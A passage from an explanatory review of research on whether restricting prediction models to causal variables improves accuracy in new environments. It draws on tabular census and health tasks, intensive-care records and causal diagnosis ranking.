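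Nastl and Hardt also tried methods that are meant to find stable features by themselves, including Ahuja and colleagues' combination of invariance and an information bottleneck. Eight tasks had the two or more training environments that these methods need. On those tasks, none of the methods improved on a standard model given the arguably causal variables. This tested compression directly on records, but the researchers chose each model's settings by its accuracy in the training environments. Choosing settings this way made the penalties too weak with the coloured digits.

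To check whether different variables would have changed the result, the researchers added or removed single variables and tried 500 random subsets per task. No subset clearly beat the full set except in a task about school exercises. The random search could easily have missed a good subset, since 25 variables have more than 33 million possible subsets.

### Missing causes and mild changes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tasks did not meet the conditions under which causal variables should help. They re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps (predicting income, public health insurance and voting). Several variables classed as causal, such as place of birth for income, were among those whose relationship to the outcome changed most between environments, while for many non-causal variables this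 relationship hardly changed. Restricting the models to causal variables had therefore removed reliable predictors while keeping unreliable ones.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified these variables or lacked data on confounders. Both are plausible, but the first can become circular. If researchers take any change in a variable's relationship to the outcome as proof that it was not causal, no data could show that causal variables are unreliable. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect causal effects to vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching much more in Tennessee than in California.

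The theory behind the restriction also requires the records to contain all the direct causes of the outcome and measure them well, which hospital records rarely do. For example, a vague answer about diet may predict diabetes less well than an accurately measured effect of the disease.

Even with perfect records, a restriction pays only if the environments differ enough. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which

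*y* = *a* *x* + *s* *b* *r* + noise.

Here *x* is the causal variable, *r* stands for the other variables, and *s* sets how strongly *r* is related to the outcome. In the training data, *s* is 1. In the simplest version, there is a single *r*, *b* is 1, and *x*, *r* and the noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. A model that uses both variables learns to add *r* to its prediction, so its average squared error in a new environment is (1 − *s*)² + 1. A model that uses only *x* has an error of *s*² + 1.

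| Relationship in the new environment | Error with both variables | Error with *x* only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (*s* = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Half as strong (*s* = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Absent (*s* = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed (*s* = −1) | 5 | 2 |

Leaving out *r* therefore reduces the error only if *r* loses more than half of its effect. Machlanski and colleagues likewise found in their simulation that the full model did better when the relationship was unchanged and worse when it was reversed.

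In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue that a dataset is a suitable test of causal methods only if its misleading relationships reverse or weaken enough in the new environment. Some of the health tasks may fail this condition. Their environments were racial groups for diabetes, weight categories for high blood pressure, and insurance types for death in hospital. Differences between such groups need not resemble a change in treatment policy or equipment. But if real environments often differ this little, developers have little reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

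Nastl and Hardt themselves name two medical tasks where causal methods may be useful: predicting pneumonia risk outside hospital, and predicting deaths at a hospital that changed its record system in 2008. At that hospital, models trained on raw measurements from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change. Accuracy stayed surprisingly stable when researchers had first merged different measurements of the same bodily quantity into clinical concepts. This merging is a form of compression, but medical experts decided what to merge.

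### Useful effects of a disease

A model restricted to causes cannot use symptoms, because symptoms are effects of the disease. Machlanski and colleagues consider this a serious loss of information, and Nastl and Hardt's results are consistent with this. In all five of their tasks that had anticausal variables (effects of the target), adding these to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new environment.

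In the training environments, however, models using only the anticausal variables did no better than always giving the most common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. The anticausal variables for diabetes included heart disease, which diabetes can cause biologically, and health insurance, which patients may get because treatment is expensive. The experiment did not separate these two types of effect, so it cannot show whether disease features are more reliable than effects of decisions, such as chest drains.

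### Predictions in intensive care

In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) report better results for causal selection. They used records of 187,427 patients to predict six outcomes within the next 24 hours. For each outcome, their method selected 17 to 27 of the 39 available variables. They trained it on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones, then repeated the experiment by training on patients admitted up to 2014 and testing on those admitted later.

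The supplement, *Causally-distilled Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, compares the model using the selected variables with a version fine-tuned on all 39. The table gives AUROCs in percent. "Invariance" means invariant risk minimisation with all the variables.

| Outcome | Older patients: selected | Older patients: all | Older patients: invariance | Later patients: selected | Later patients: all | Later patients: invariance |
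|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 86.6 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Acute respiratory distress | 65.1 | 65.9 | 63.6 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 63.9 |
| Circulatory failure | 83.4 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Death | 86.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 89.3 |
| Delirium | 73.4 | 73.6 | 73.0 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 72.8 |
| Sepsis | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.7 |

The model with the selected variables beat the invariance method in seven of the 12 comparisons, which is a good result with about half the inputs. But the model with all the variables beat the one with the selected variables in 11 of the 12, which supports Nastl and Hardt. The study also did not hold back any hospital for testing.

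Cheng and colleagues use "causal" in a weaker sense than the rest of the debate. They use Granger causality, under which a variable counts as a cause if changing it changes the network's prediction. One supposed cause of acute kidney injury is creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors measure to diagnose the injury. A chest drain could likewise count as a cause of pneumothorax, the condition it treats.

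The strongest evidence for causal ideas comes from a method that does not exclude variables for being non-causal. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. It gives the example of drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be much the same everywhere, but their link with death depends on which patients doctors give them to.

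Their method adds a penalty to the usual squared error. For each training database *e*, the penalty is

(γ − 1) × *n*<sub>e</sub> × (average error in *e*)²,

where *n*<sub>e</sub> is the number of observations. Positive and negative errors cancel in the average, so the penalty applies only when predictions are systematically too high or too low in a database. When γ is 1, there is no penalty. A larger γ discourages the model from relying on relationships that shift between databases.

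Londschien and colleagues trained tree-based models on up to six databases and tested them on a database left out of training. When the models predicted creatinine a day ahead, a suitable penalty reduced the squared error by about 1% in four databases and 3% in a Chinese children's hospital, the most unusual of the nine databases. These gains are small, but for some databases, a model trained only on local patients needed about twice as many patients to match the penalised model as to match the unpenalised one. At the children's hospital, though, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match either model.

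Developers may not achieve the full gain, because they have to choose γ without data from the new hospital. The usual procedure, which leaves out each training database in turn, typically gave values between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider these too low for the most unusual hospitals.

*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) proposes another penalty that keeps all the variables. The penalty grows with the difference between a variable's statistical contribution to the prediction and its estimated causal contribution. It therefore depends on the causal estimate, which would be wrong for asthma unless it accounted for treatment.

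### Ranking diseases by what they explain

Causal knowledge can also help after a model has received all the evidence. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) uses it to rank possible diagnoses. Its example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among such patients, so a standard algorithm may rank it highly. But emphysema is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and angina explains them better.

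One measure, expected disablement, is the number of the patient's symptoms expected to disappear if doctors cured the disease and changed nothing else. A disease that cannot cause any of the symptoms scores zero, however likely the patient is to have it. Calculating this requires a model of how diseases produce symptoms, which doctors and epidemiologists supplied. The standard and causal algorithms both used that model with the same evidence.

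The researchers compared the algorithms with 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. Each algorithm could list as many diseases as the doctor had listed for that case. The doctors' lists included the correct disease in 71.4% of cases, the standard algorithm's in 72.5% and the causal algorithm's in 77.3%. When only the first choice counted, the causal algorithm's gain over the standard one was smaller, at about 2.5 percentage points. An *Author Correction* (2021) discloses that all three researchers worked for the company Babylon Health.

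These results do not conflict with Nastl and Hardt's, because the causal algorithm kept all the evidence that the standard one used. They also provide little information about shortcuts in training data. Experts specified the disease model and other doctors wrote the test cases, so neither algorithm could learn a hospital's treatment habits.

### From named variables to images

The finding that more information usually helps applies to images only where the misleading relationship stays fairly stable. Some imaging shortcuts change far more. If a model trained on treated patients is used on people who have not yet seen a doctor, the drain is no longer related to pneumothorax at all, which corresponds to *s* = 0 in the simulation. Leaving the drain out would then be worth some loss of accuracy in the archive. Between two hospitals that treat pneumothorax the same way, leaving it out might only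 reduce accuracy.

Results on photographs are mixed. Nastl and Hardt mention promising work on recognising wild animals and urban scenes. They also mention a large comparison on image datasets in which no method for handling new environments consistently beat ordinary training.

Mistakes like the asthma rule are also harder to find and correct in models that use images. Doctors could question that rule because asthma was a named variable with its own term in the model. A number in an image representation has neither a name nor its own term, unless developers use something like a concept bottleneck, and even then the number may carry information beyond the concept it is named for.

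Automatic methods are unlikely to fill this gap soon, since they struggle even when people have already named the variables. Nastl and Hardt ran a standard algorithm for discovering causes on 14 of their tasks, and it reported causes of the outcome in only four. In one of those, it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though that is more plausibly a result. With X-rays, an algorithm would have to identify the variables first.
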